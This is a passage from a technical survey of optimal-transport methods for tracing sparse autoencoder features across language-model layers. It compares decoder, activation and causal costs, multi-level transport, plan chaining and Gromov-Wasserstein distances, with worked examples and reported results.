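|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% of tokens | 2 | 33% | 90% | 22% |
| B | 1% of tokens | 10 | 33% | 9% | 56% |
| C | 0.1% of tokens | 20 | 33% | 1% | 22% |

The masses limit the transported fractions. In a balanced plan, latent $k$ receives exactly $b_k$, so latent $j$ can send it at most a fraction $b_k/a_j$ of its own mass. A high-energy latent therefore can't send most of its mass to a low-energy one, however similar they are. The mass moved along each link can also be measured as a fraction of the sender's mass or of the receiver's. In one pair of latents for family words, Suvorikova and colleagues found that the first sends almost 99% of its mass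 to the second, but this makes up only 55% of the second's mass.

Energy works well as a measure of mass when a latent splits into later latents that fire on separate inputs. Suppose "animals" has activation $z$, and one later latent takes over the full activation on texts about pets while another does so on texts about wild animals. Their energies add up to the original energy. But if two later latents share the original direction and each fires at $z/2$ on every input, they produce the same vector as the original while each has only a quarter of its energy, so half of the mass disappears. Adding the separate energies leaves out the term $2\,\mathbb{E}[h_j h_k]\, d_j \cdot d_k$, which measures how much the latents' contributions reinforce each other when they fire together. The way an SAE divides a feature among its latents can therefore change the feature's mass.

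Suvorikova and colleagues compare SAEs trained at one location in a model, not across layers. Energy is easy to calculate at each layer, but normalising it causes a problem across layers because the residual stream's vectors grow with depth. Suppose the "animals" group has half of a layer's energy. If its energy stays the same in the next layer while that of everything else doubles, its share falls to a third. Balanced transport must then send at least a third of the group's mass to unrelated latents, even though its energy has not fallen. Unbalanced transport can leave this excess unmatched.

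Energy also depends on the text, so "animals" might have a large share of it in children's stories and almost none in legal contracts. Low-energy latents can still matter for the transport cost. In the larger dictionaries that Suvorikova and colleagues tested, the group with the lowest 10% of the energy accounted for 28–40% of that cost.

### Two routes to groups

There are two ways to get from latents to concept groups. One is to compute a plan between latents and add up its entries afterwards. For a group $I$ in the first layer and a group $J$ in the second, Suvorikova and colleagues define the group's transported fraction as

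$$\theta(I, J) = \frac{P(I \times J)}{a(I)}, \qquad P(I \times J) = \sum_{j \in I} \sum_{k \in J} P_{jk}, \qquad a(I) = \sum_{j \in I} a_j$$

This is the mass-weighted average of the members' fractions, so a single strong latent can determine most of it. The fractions from $I$ add up to 100% if every latent in the second layer belongs to exactly one group. If groups overlap, some mass counts twice. A researcher can try a different grouping without recomputing the plan.

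The other way is to cluster the latents in each layer first, give each cluster the total mass of its members, and transport mass between clusters. With 200 clusters per layer, the plan has 40,000 entries, whereas a plan between two dictionaries of 16,000 latents has 256 million. The drawback is that a single number has to represent the transport cost between two whole clusters.

An invented example shows what this can hide. In the first layer, "animals" contains latents for dogs and wolves, and "places" contains latents for kitchens and forests. The next layer has the same four latents but groups dogs and kitchens in "home" and wolves and forests in "wilderness". Each latent has a mass of 0.25. The transport cost per unit of mass is 0 between latents of the same name and 1 between any others.

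The plan between latents sends each latent to the one with the same name. Adding up the entries by group shows that "animals" sends half of its mass to "home" and half to "wilderness", as does "places". If the researcher instead clusters first and sets the cost between two groups to the average cost between their members, all four costs are 0.75, because every pair of groups has exactly one latent in common. Every admissible plan is then equally good. A standard exact solver would return a one-to-one plan, perhaps with all of "animals" going to "home", and the result would no longer show the splits and merges. Even a tiny difference in the costs could make such a plan the only optimum.

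Adding up the latents' entries carries a different risk, because entropic regularisation makes every entry positive and small errors accumulate. If smoothing alone sends 0.01% of a group's mass to each of 1,000 unrelated latents, those latents together receive 10% of the group's mass. A useful baseline for the fraction sent to a group $J$ is $b(J)$, the total mass of $J$, because the product plan, which ignores transport costs, sends exactly that fraction of every group's mass to $J$.

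Suvorikova and colleagues prove limits on how much mass can stray. They pair each group $A_g$ in one dictionary with a group $B_g$ in the other, for $K$ pairs in all. The mass that crosses between unpaired groups is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{g=1}^{K} \big| a(A_g) - b(B_g) \big|$$

because a group cannot send its counterpart more than the counterpart can hold. If paired groups have equal masses, this minimum is zero. There is also an upper limit if every link between unpaired groups costs at least $\gamma$ more than any link within a pair. In their form of the entropic problem, the stray mass is then at most $\varepsilon \log(K+1)/\gamma$. For 50 pairs and $\gamma = 1$, this is 39% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 4% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. These are worst cases, and the true figure may be much lower. Real concept groups also need not have such a clear gap in costs.

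### How to form the groups

Suvorikova and colleagues take the groups as given, but a researcher has to choose them. One option is to cluster latents with similar decoder directions, which requires only the weights. Another is to cluster latents that fire on the same inputs. These methods can disagree completely. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together. Latents for dogs and wolves probably rarely fire on the same token, so clustering by token would tend to separate them, but clustering by document might well group them together.

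Community detection is another way to group features. Balcells and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small, but they linked latents in adjacent layers, so their communities include latents from different layers. Such communities can suggest which concepts to study, but they are a poor basis for testing a transport plan, because a plan based on the same cross-layer similarity that defined the groups will tend to send mass within them. Clustering each layer separately avoids this circularity.

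The number of groups also matters. If a researcher divides one layer into 100 groups and the next into 200, many concepts will seem to split only because the second grouping is finer.

### Multi-Level Optimal Transport

Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, use transport at two levels. They compare two networks, with neurons as the small units and whole layers as the groups. Let the first network have $L$ layers and the second $M$. The method works as follows:

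1. For every pair of layers $r$ and $s$, find the soft matching plan $Q_{rs}$ between their neurons. The cost is low for neurons whose responses correlate.
2. Enter the minimum cost of this inner plan in a table as $C_{rs}$, the cost of matching layer $r$ to layer $s$.
3. Give each layer of the first network a mass of $1/L$ and each layer of the second a mass of $1/M$, and find the outer plan $P$ that minimises $\sum_{r,s} C_{rs} P_{rs}$.

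The result is tested by predicting the responses of one network's neurons from those of the other. The prediction for each layer is a mixture of the other network's layers, where the outer plan gives the weights and the inner plans match the neurons. The score is the average correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out inputs.

For language models, Shah and Khosla used 2,552 prompts and models of different sizes from the Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 families. They compared the method with two alternatives. One shuffles the rows of the outer plan, so each layer gets another layer's mixture. The other matches each layer to the single layer with the lowest inner cost.

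| Models | Multi-level | Shuffled layers | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| Llama 1B and Qwen 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3B and Qwen 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 |

The multi-level plan has the highest score in every row, but shuffling the layers lowers its score only a little. In four of the six comparisons, the shuffled plan still beats the best single layer. When Shah and Khosla kept only the largest link in each row of the outer plan, the score fell below that of the best single layer in all six. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging over several layers, and less from finding the right ones.

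The plans look orderly, with early layers matching early layers and late ones matching late ones. Shah and Khosla measure this with a score that is 1 when all the mass lies on the diagonal. Their language-model plans score 0.83–0.96, compared with 0.59–0.93 for single-layer matching. A plan that spread its mass evenly would score about 0.67, so the order is real. Linear regression from the best single layer predicts the neurons far better, with prediction scores of 0.69–0.85, but it did not recover the order of the layers.

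Shah and Khosla got a cleaner result with brain data. They compared functional MRI scans of four people who viewed the same 1,000 images, treating seven visual regions as the layers and voxels, small blocks of brain tissue, as the neurons. The outer plan matched each region to the same region in the other person. Prediction scores were 0.197–0.244, about the same as for single-region matching, and shuffling the regions cut them to 0.109–0.135. Both sides had seven regions of equal mass, so the plan had to be one-to-one and could not have shown a split.

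They also pooled all the voxels into one large transport problem that ignored the regions, much like a plan between latents that ignores concept groups. The scores fell to 0.158–0.184, so matching within regions helped. However, these regions have well-established boundaries, unlike clusters of latents.

In vision models, the basic method beat single-layer matching in only five of ten comparisons. When both methods could also rotate a layer's coordinates before matching, it won all ten, scoring 0.580–0.850 against 0.283–0.596. Shah and Khosla attribute this to the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special meaning. But after a rotation, the matched units are mixtures of the original neurons, so it is harder to tell which unit corresponds to which. SAE latents have their own directions, so using them may reduce the need for rotation.

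The same procedure could link concept groups, with latents in place of neurons and groups in place of layers, and it would save computing time. Shah and Khosla estimate that an inner plan for $n$ neurons takes about $n^3 \log n$ operations. By that estimate, dividing the 16,000 latents of each layer into 200 equal groups would reduce the total work more than 400-fold compared with a single plan for all the latents.

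But the two-level design handles splits poorly. Each inner plan matches all of one group to all of another, so if "animals" splits into "pets" and "wild animals", the inner plan from "animals" to "pets" must also match the wild-animal latents to latents in "pets". This raises the transport cost of a correct link. And if the outer plan sends 60% of "animals" to "pets", it does not show which latents make up the 60%. The design also gives every layer the same mass. Applied to concept groups, this would count a group of five latents as much as a group of five hundred. Using the groups' energies as masses in the outer problem would avoid this.

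### Chaining plans over several layers

The chaining used earlier to follow "animals" to "dogs" works for whole tables of transported fractions. If $T^{(1)}$ holds the fractions from the first layer to the second and $T^{(2)}$ those from the second to the third, the fraction of item $j$ that reaches item $l$ is

$$T^{(1 \to 3)}_{jl} = \sum_k T^{(1)}_{jk}\, T^{(2)}_{kl}$$

Because chaining treats all the mass in an item as mixed, it can mislead when a merge is followed by a split. Suppose $x$ and $y$, with a mass of 0.5 each, merge into $m$, and $m$ then divides into $x'$ and $y'$, again with 0.5 each. The product of the two tables is

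$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Half of $x$ goes to $x'$ and half to $y'$. For example, $x$ could be "direct speech", $y$ "according to" and $m$ "attribution", with the two narrower concepts returning in the third layer as $x'$ and $y'$. The network may have kept these two concepts separate throughout, while the SAE at the middle layer learned only one broad latent for both. The product would be the same if the network had mixed them.

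A direct plan between the first and third layers can distinguish these cases. If $x'$ fires on the same inputs as $x$, and $y'$ on the same inputs as $y$, a cost based on activations sends all of $x$ to $x'$ and all of $y$ to $y'$. Suvorikova and colleagues measure the disagreement between a chained and a direct plan as half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Here the disagreement is 0.5, so the two plans place half of the mass differently.

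They also prove that chaining is exact in an idealised case where concepts only ever split and the parts fire on separate inputs. The chained plan then equals the direct one if the masses are energies, the costs compare activations and there is no entropic regularisation. With a small regularisation strength $\varepsilon$, the difference between the plans is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. This holds because each part has a single parent, so mass from different sources never mixes.

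Some mixing comes from adding up groups too early. Suppose $m$ is a group of two latents. One receives $x$ and passes it to $x'$, and the other receives $y$ and passes it to $y'$. Chaining the plans between latents keeps $x$ and $y$ apart, but chaining the group fractions mixes them. Multiplying the latents' tables first and adding up the groups at the end is therefore safer, though it does not help if $m$ is a single latent.

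Small errors also build up along the chain. If each plan sends 98% of a group's mass to its true successors, only about 60% is still in the right place after the 25 steps needed to cross the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, unless some of the lost mass later returns to the correct features.

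## Cost functions between features of different layers

A researcher has to choose the ground cost as well as the masses. Setting a low cost between two latents amounts to treating them as versions of the same concept, so the choice of cost defines what "the same concept" means. Two latents might add similar directions to the residual stream, fire on the same tokens, or change the model's output in the same way, and none of these guarantees the others.

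Suvorikova and colleagues put all three kinds of similarity into one form. Each represents latent $j$ as a vector $\Phi(j)$ of length one, takes the inner product of two such vectors as the similarity $s_{jk}$, and uses their squared distance as the cost:

$$C_{jk} = \|\Phi(j) - \Phi(k)\|^2 = 2(1 - s_{jk})$$

Identical latents have a cost of 0, perpendicular ones a cost of 2, and opposite ones a cost of 4. The costs differ only in what $\Phi$ contains. (The cost of Cao and colleagues, the Wasserstein distance between the contexts where two features fire most strongly, has a different form.)

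### Decoder directions

The decoder cost uses the latents' decoder directions, scaled to unit length:

$$s^{\text{dec}}_{jk} = d_j \cdot d_k$$

The decoder cost is based on the cosine similarity between decoder vectors, which Feature Flow also uses. It needs only the SAEs' weights, so one matrix multiplication computes it for every pair of features. Rotating both layers' coordinates in the same way doesn't change it, but rotating only one layer's does. Using it between layers therefore assumes that a direction has the same meaning before and after the layer.

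The additive residual stream makes this plausible, but how plausible depends on the size of the updates. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports the average length of an update relative to the stream for several language models. The ratio is 0.54 in the 12-layer Pythia-160M, 0.37 in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B and 0.18 in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. Geometrically, an update with a ratio of 0.18 can turn the stream's vector by at most about 10 degrees, and one with a ratio of 0.54 by at most about 33 degrees.

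But a latent usually contributes only a small part of the residual stream vector. If its contribution is 5% as long as the vector, an update about 7% as long as the vector can replace it with a perpendicular contribution of the same length. The stream's direction would barely change, but the decoder cost between the old and new latents would be 2, the same as for unrelated latents. The weak link at layer 17 in the particle-physics chain of Laptev and colleagues may be a mild case of this.

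Even unrelated directions are rarely exactly perpendicular. In a space with $n$ coordinates, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude around $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.036 for the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small. The latents in a large dictionary can't be much closer to perpendicular on average. Suvorikova and colleagues give a lower bound on the mean squared cosine within a dictionary of $m$ latents, $(m-n)/(n(m-1))$. For 6,144 latents in 768 dimensions, the square root of this bound is 0.034. If a layer scrambled the coordinates, every cost would be close to 2, with small random differences, and a balanced solver would still return a complete plan.

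A shared direction isn't sufficient either. Suppose the activations at some location lie along one direction $g$, with varying strength $z$. One latent fires with strength $z$ when $z \leq 2$, another fires with strength $z$ when $z > 2$, and both have the decoder direction $g$. Together they reconstruct every activation exactly. Their decoder cost is 0, but they never fire on the same input. They could represent mild and strong approval, which a researcher might or might not count as one concept.

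### Activation patterns

The activation cost compares when latents fire and how strongly:

$$C_{jk} = 2(1 - \rho_{jk}), \qquad \rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j h_k]}{r_j\, r_k}, \qquad r_j = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]}$$

Here $r_j$ is the root-mean-square activation of latent $j$, and the averages run over tokens from a chosen text corpus. Activations are never negative, so $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 and the cost between 0 and 2. To compute the cost, a researcher runs the corpus through the model, encodes each token with both SAEs and keeps running sums of the products of their activations. With 80 active latents per token in each layer, each token adds to only 6,400 entries of the table.

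The activation cost doesn't use decoder directions, so the layers can have different widths, and rotating one layer's space doesn't change the cost. Neither does multiplying all of a latent's activations by a constant. The cost only requires activations from both layers on the same tokens, which makes it the easiest of the three to use between layers.

The activation cost fails when different features always occur together. Suppose the activations are $z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular. Two latents with directions $g_1$ and $g_2$ can reconstruct them exactly by both firing at $z$. Their activation cost is 0 and their decoder cost is 2. The choice of text can create this situation in practice. If Texas is the only state mentioned in a collection of documents, latents for "Texas" and "US state" may be impossible to tell apart by their activations, but those activations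 would differ on more varied text.

Suvorikova and colleagues measured how much the choice of text affects transport cost for SAEs trained on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. They compared five SAEs of the same layer on stories about animals and on stories about families. The average transport cost was about 2.6% higher on the family stories. Changes in the latents' energies accounted for 64% of this difference and changes in the cost table for the other 36%.

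Another problem is that $\rho$ doesn't subtract the latents' average activations. Suppose two latents fire on every token and vary independently, each with a mean activation of 1 and a variance of 0.25. Their Pearson correlation is zero, but $\rho = 1/1.25 = 0.8$, which gives a low cost of 0.4. So latents that fire on almost every token can have a low cost even if their activations are unrelated. Using the Pearson correlation, as Balcells and colleagues did, avoids this. In the TinyStories SAEs, the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching is 0.57 by $\rho$ and 0.48 by Pearson correlation.

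Another problem arises only between layers, because attention moves information from one token to another. A concept may therefore change its position in the text as it moves through the network. A latent at layer 5 might fire on "New" in "New York City", while its successor at layer 6 fires on "City". They never fire on the same token, so their cost is 2. Averaging each latent's activation over a whole document before comparing would link them, but would also link many latents that merely occur in documents on the same topic.

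### Effects on the output

The causal cost compares what happens when each latent is removed. Let $F$ be the part of the network from the SAE's location to the output, such as the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. If $a(x)$ is the activation on input $x$, removing latent $j$ changes the output by

$$e_j(x) = F\big(a(x) - h_j(x)\, d_j\big) - F\big(a(x)\big)$$

The similarity is the average inner product of two such changes, divided by their root-mean-square lengths:

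$$s^{\text{caus}}_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2}}$$

The similarity ranges from −1 to 1, so the cost ranges from 0 to 4. Outputs have the same coordinates regardless of which layer the latent came from, so the layers don't need common coordinates. But the cost depends on the text and on which outputs the researcher includes. The similarity is also undefined for a latent whose removal changes none of these outputs.

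This is also by far the most expensive of the three costs. A 500-token passage with 80 active latents per token would require 40,000 separate removals per layer, each with its own run through the rest of the network. A cheaper approximation uses the Jacobian $J(x)$, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every coordinate of the activation:

$$e_j(x) \approx -h_j(x)\, J(x)\, d_j$$

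The approximation works when removing a latent is a small change for the network. Suvorikova and colleagues bound its error in terms of the curvature of $F$ along the removal path. The curvature at the starting point alone doesn't bound the error, as they show with $F(z) = z + Kz^3$ at $z = 0$, where the curvature is zero. Removing a contribution of 1 changes the output by $-(1+K)$, but the approximation gives $-1$ for any $K$, which has the wrong sign when $K = -2$.

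Between layers, the causal cost can also fail to distinguish a concept from what it produces. Suppose a layer 5 latent represents "the question asks for the capital of Texas", and layer 6 erases it and writes an "Austin" latent. If the question latent affects the output only through the "Austin" latent, removing either one has the same effect, so the causal cost between them is 0. Someone studying a circuit might want to find this match, but reporting the question and the answer as the same concept would be misleading. *PLOT* also matches by the effects of interventions.

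### How the three costs are related

The two examples of exact reconstruction above come from a proof by Suvorikova and colleagues. Because reconstruction is perfect in both, decoder similarity and activation similarity aren't interchangeable, however good the SAEs are.

Causal similarity has a closer relationship with the other two. If the Jacobian is the same for every input, then the linear approximation gives

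$$s^{\text{caus}}_{jk} = \rho_{jk}\, \cos(J d_j, J d_k)$$

This follows because each effect is an activation times a fixed vector, so the average inner product of two effects is the average product of their activations times the inner product of their vectors. A cosine is at most 1 in absolute value, so causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity. When the Jacobian varies between inputs, a similar bound holds, but it weights each input by how strong the latents' effects are on that input.

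A latent for the spelling "colour" and one for "color" might raise and lower exactly the same outputs. But if they never fire on the same token, $\rho$ is 0 and, by the bound, so is their causal similarity. The causal cost is low only for latents that have the same effects on the same inputs, so it would miss a role that two latents share in different texts.

The decoder cost has no such relationship with the causal cost, because $J$ can change the angles between directions. Perpendicular directions can have identical effects, and nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects if the component they share doesn't influence the output. For example, let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors with $Ju = 0$, and take two latents with directions proportional to $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$. Their decoder cosine is 0.98, which gives a cost of 0.04. But their effects point in opposite directions,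 so their causal similarity is $-\rho$. If they always fire together in the same proportion, their causal cost is 4.

Two invented latents at one location show how far the three costs can differ. The text has three equally common kinds of token, on which latent $j$ has activations 4, 3 and 0 and latent $k$ has activations 4, 0 and 3. Their directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activation similarity is $16/(5 \times 5) = 0.64$ and the decoder similarity is 0.6. For the causal similarity, suppose the output is linear in the stream and consists of score A, score B or both, where A is the first coordinate and B is the first coordinate minus the second.

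| Cost | Similarity | Cost of moving one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Activation | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Causal, score A only | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Causal, score B only | −0.64 | 3.28 |
| Causal, both scores | 0.29 | 1.43 |

Both latents raise score A. For score B, $j$ contributes 1 per unit of activation and $k$ contributes $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$, so their effects have opposite signs. The latents are the same in these rows, so a causal cost is only meaningful together with the outputs used to compute it.

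Such differences can also change the plan. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case with absorption, where a specific latent takes over a general latent's activity on the inputs where both apply. For example, suppose one SAE has a latent for all birds, with an energy of 1, and one for penguins, with an energy of 0.125. A second SAE of the same layer has a latent for birds other than penguins, with an energy of 0.5, and a combined latent that carries both contributions on texts about penguins, with an energy of 0.625. Under the activation cost, the exact plan sends half of "birds" to each latent in the second SAE and all of "penguins" to the combined latent, which matches how the features changed between the two SAEs.

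Now suppose the cost is causal and the only output is the score for the word "flies". "Birds" raises this score and "penguins" lowers it by the same amount per unit of activation. But "birds" fires twice as strongly as "penguins" on penguin texts, so the combined latent raises the score. Its effect is therefore opposite to that of "penguins", and the cost between them is 4. "Birds other than penguins" never fires together with "penguins", so the cost between them is only 2. The optimal plan now sends all of "penguins" to "birds other than penguins" and increases the share of "birds" that goes to the combined latent from 50% to 62.5%.

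Some evidence suggests that the choice of cost also matters in trained SAEs. The five TinyStories SAEs have 64 latents each and differ only in their initial weights. About 1% of their latents have a counterpart with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, while 29–31% have one with an activation similarity of at least 0.7. Part of the gap arises because activation similarities can't be negative and are computed without subtracting the latents' averages, which makes 0.7 easier to reach. Still, the two measures would lead to very different conclusions about how many features the SAEs share.

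### From one location to two layers

Suvorikova and colleagues assume that both SAEs read the same location in the model. The algebra shows which of their results survive when one SAE reads layer 5 and the other reads layer 6:

| Result at one location | Between two layers |
|---|---|
| The decoder cost compares directions | Holds only if both layers share coordinates |
| The activation cost lies between 0 and 2 | Unchanged, if both SAEs encode the same tokens |
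| The causal cost compares output changes | Unchanged, if each latent is removed at its own layer |
| For a constant Jacobian, causal similarity is $\rho_{jk}\cos(Jd_j, Jd_k)$ | Each layer needs its own Jacobian |
| Causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity | Holds if both Jacobians are constant |
| Perfect reconstruction doesn't tie directions to activations | The proof no longer applies directly, because the SAEs reconstruct different vectors |

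The separate Jacobians make an important difference. Let $A$ be the derivative of the stream after layer 6 with respect to the stream before it. By the chain rule, $J_5 = J_6 A$, so

$$s^{\text{caus}}_{jk} = \rho_{jk}\, \cos(J_6 A d_j,\; J_6 d_k)$$

The formula compares $d_k$ with $A d_j$, which is $d_j$ after it passes through the layer. Since layer 6 adds an update to the stream, $A$ is the identity plus the derivative of that update. If the update changes little in response to $d_j$, then $A d_j$ is close to $d_j$, and the decoder cosine compares roughly the right directions. If the update changes a lot, it is better to compare $A d_j$ with $d_k$. In a transformer, $A$ varies between inputs and includes effects on other tokens, so computing this correction also requires sample text.

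Suppose, as an extreme example of what can go wrong, that the stream has two coordinates and layer 6 swaps them. The direction for "animals" changes from $(1, 0)$ at layer 5 to $(0, 1)$ at layer 6, and the direction for "places" changes from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$. Each concept's latent fires on the same tokens at both layers, the two concepts never occur together, and all the masses are equal.

With the decoder cost, the optimal plan sends all of "animals" to "places" and all of "places" to "animals". This is completely wrong, but the plan appears perfect because its total cost is 0. With the activation cost, each latent goes to the one with the same name, also at a total cost of 0. The causal cost gives the same correct answer if the researcher uses each layer's own Jacobian. But if the researcher uses the Jacobian of layer 6 (here, the identity) for both layers, every cost in the table is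 2 and the plan contains no information.

Real layers don't swap all their coordinates, and the cross-layer results for decoder directions described earlier suggest that many directions persist. But the example shows that a low transport cost can't confirm the assumption behind the decoder cost. The activation cost doesn't use that assumption, so computing it as well gives a simple check. A link that appears under both costs is better supported than one that appears under only one.

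Errors in the costs also affect the plan. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that if no cost changes by more than $\delta$ and the masses stay fixed, the mass on any chosen set of links changes by at most $\delta/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the entropic regularisation. This holds for any table of costs, including costs between layers, and is a reason not to make $\varepsilon$ as small as possible. In an earlier example with 50 pairs of equal mass, a cost gap of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit on stray mass between unpaired groups was 4%. If the costs contain errors of up to 0.01, $\delta/\varepsilon$ is 1 and that guarantee disappears. The best choice of $\varepsilon$ is then about 0.05, which gives a limit of about 40%. This is a worst case, but it suggests estimating the activation costs from plenty of text before reducing $\varepsilon$.

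### Spaces without common coordinates

What if two layers share neither coordinates nor a list of matched tokens? The Gromov-Wasserstein distance uses only distances within each layer. Let $D_{jj'}$ be the distance between items $j$ and $j'$ in the first layer and $D'_{kk'}$ the distance between $k$ and $k'$ in the second. The items could be latents, with distances between their decoder directions, or the model's representations of different passages. The problem is

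$$\min_{P} \sum_{j,j',k,k'} \big( D_{jj'} - D'_{kk'} \big)^2\, P_{jk}\, P_{j'k'}$$

with the usual constraints on the rows and columns of $P$. If the plan matches $j$ to $k$ and $j'$ to $k'$, it pays for any difference between the distance from $j$ to $j'$ and the distance from $k$ to $k'$. A good plan therefore matches items that are close in one layer to items that are close in the other.

Rotating, reflecting or shifting either layer does not affect the result, because none of these changes the distances. The order of the items does not matter either. Multiplying all the distances in one layer by a constant does change the result. The residual stream's vectors grow with depth, so distances between passages need normalising first, or the growth alone will make later layers look different.

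The two entries of $P$ multiplied together make this problem much harder than ordinary transport. Take two items in each layer, at a distance of 1 from each other and with a mass of 0.5 each. Every admissible plan has the form

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} t & 0.5 - t \\ 0.5 - t & t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0 \leq t \leq 0.5$$

and the objective works out as $8t(0.5 - t)$. It is zero at $t = 0.5$, where each item goes to its namesake, and also at $t = 0$, where the items swap. Halfway between these two perfect plans, at $t = 0.25$, it reaches its maximum of 0.5. In ordinary transport, a mixture of two optimal plans is always optimal. Here it is the worst plan of all, so the problem is not convex.

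Seyedi and colleagues note that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large instance. A common approach is to solve a series of ordinary transport problems:

1. Start with some plan $P$, such as the product plan.
2. Treat this plan as fixed and compute the cost of each link, $C_{jk} = \sum_{j',k'} (D_{jj'} - D'_{kk'})^2 P_{j'k'}$.
3. Solve the ordinary transport problem with these costs.
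4. Move $P$ towards the solution by the amount that lowers the objective most, and repeat until it stops improving.

This procedure can stop at a plan that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. In the example with two items, the product plan is the midpoint $t = 0.25$, where every link has the same cost in step 2, so the costs don't indicate which way to move. Seyedi and colleagues propose running the solver from several starting plans and keeping the best result. This reduces the risk, but a better plan may still exist.

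The sum over four indices is also hard to compute for large layers. With 16,000 latents per layer, it has more than $10^{16}$ terms. Because the differences are squared, matrix multiplication can reduce the work to around $n^3$ operations per round, or about $4 \times 10^{12}$. Two sets of 200 concept groups would need only about 8 million operations per round.

The example also shows that symmetric arrangements are ambiguous. If "dogs" and "wolves" are equally far from "tulips" in both layers, swapping them leaves every distance unchanged, so a plan that sends "dogs" to "wolves" and "wolves" to "dogs" is as good as the correct one. Exact symmetries are probably rare in a large dictionary, but approximate ones should be common. Most decoder directions are nearly perpendicular, so most distances between them are close to $\sqrt{2}$, and only a latent's few close neighbours help to identify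 it.

Fused Gromov-Wasserstein transport can resolve some of this ambiguity by adding an ordinary cost between the layers. In a common form, a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

$$\min_{P}\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{j,k} C_{jk} P_{jk} + \alpha \sum_{j,j',k,k'} \big( D_{jj'} - D'_{kk'} \big)^2 P_{jk} P_{j'k'}$$

If $C$ is the activation cost, latents that fire together tend to be matched, and the distances within each layer help choose between matches when the activations don't settle the choice. Seyedi and colleagues also mention partial and unbalanced versions, which can leave some items unmatched.

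For two layers of one network, though, there is usually little reason to discard the matching between tokens. The activation cost doesn't require the layers to share coordinates, and it gives an ordinary transport problem that a solver can reliably solve. Gromov-Wasserstein transport makes more sense when the same concept appears on different tokens in different layers, or when the layers come from models with different tokenizers.

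### Gromov-Wasserstein comparisons of whole layers

Two studies have used this distance to compare layers. Both match examples, so their transport plans don't directly identify which features correspond. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues, October 2024) proposed using the distance to divide a network into parts that do different things. The method records each layer's representations of $n$ examples and computes the distances between them, then computes the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between every pair of layers. A group of layers with small distances to each other may form one sub-network, and a jump in the distance may mark a boundary. The formula matches examples, although the paper also describes the method as matching the dimensions of the two layers.

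They chose this distance because layers may have different widths and because, in their view, even layers of equal width are unlikely to share a metric space. They report block patterns in models for algebra, language and vision. In the language model BERT on Yelp reviews, the distances indicate a change from block 9 onwards. Histograms of the distances between examples change at the same block. Computing these histograms requires no matching, so the optimisation wasn't necessary to find this boundary.

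The method also covers fewer kinds of similarity than its motivation suggests. Gao and colleagues argue that a good measure should recognise complicated relationships, such as one layer computing $\sin(x)$ and another $\sin^2(x)$, but squaring doesn't preserve distances. Two inputs whose sines are −1 and 1 are 2 apart in the first layer and have the same value in the second. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance can therefore be large even when one layer is a simple function of the other. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the distance identifies layers worth investigating but doesn't reveal what those layers compute. It could show someone tracking features where correspondences are likely to be hard to find.

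Gahtan and colleagues compared the distance with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard index of similarity between layers, in a small pilot published in September 2026. Let $H$ and $H'$ hold the representations of the same passages at two layers, one passage per row, with the mean of each column subtracted. Then

$$\text{CKA}(H, H') = \frac{\|H'^{\top} H\|_F^2}{\|H^{\top} H\|_F\; \|H'^{\top} H'\|_F}$$

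where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This equals the cosine between two tables that hold the inner products between all pairs of passages, one table for each layer. Like the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, CKA doesn't change when either layer is rotated. Unlike it, CKA uses the fact that row 12 is the same passage in both layers. If a layer exchanged the representations of two very different passages, CKA would fall, while the Gromov-Wasserstein distance would stay at zero.

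The pilot used 256 passages and three language models. For each layer, Gahtan and colleagues averaged the stream over the tokens of each passage, computed the distances between the 256 averages and divided them by their mean. They then computed the Gromov-Wasserstein distance for every pair of layers and compared it with CKA by rank correlation:

| Model | Gromov-Wasserstein and CKA | Gromov-Wasserstein and number of layers apart | CKA and number of layers apart |
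|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.47 | 0.44 | −0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.68 | 0.54 | −0.89 |
| Pythia-410M | −0.86 | 0.45 | −0.48 |

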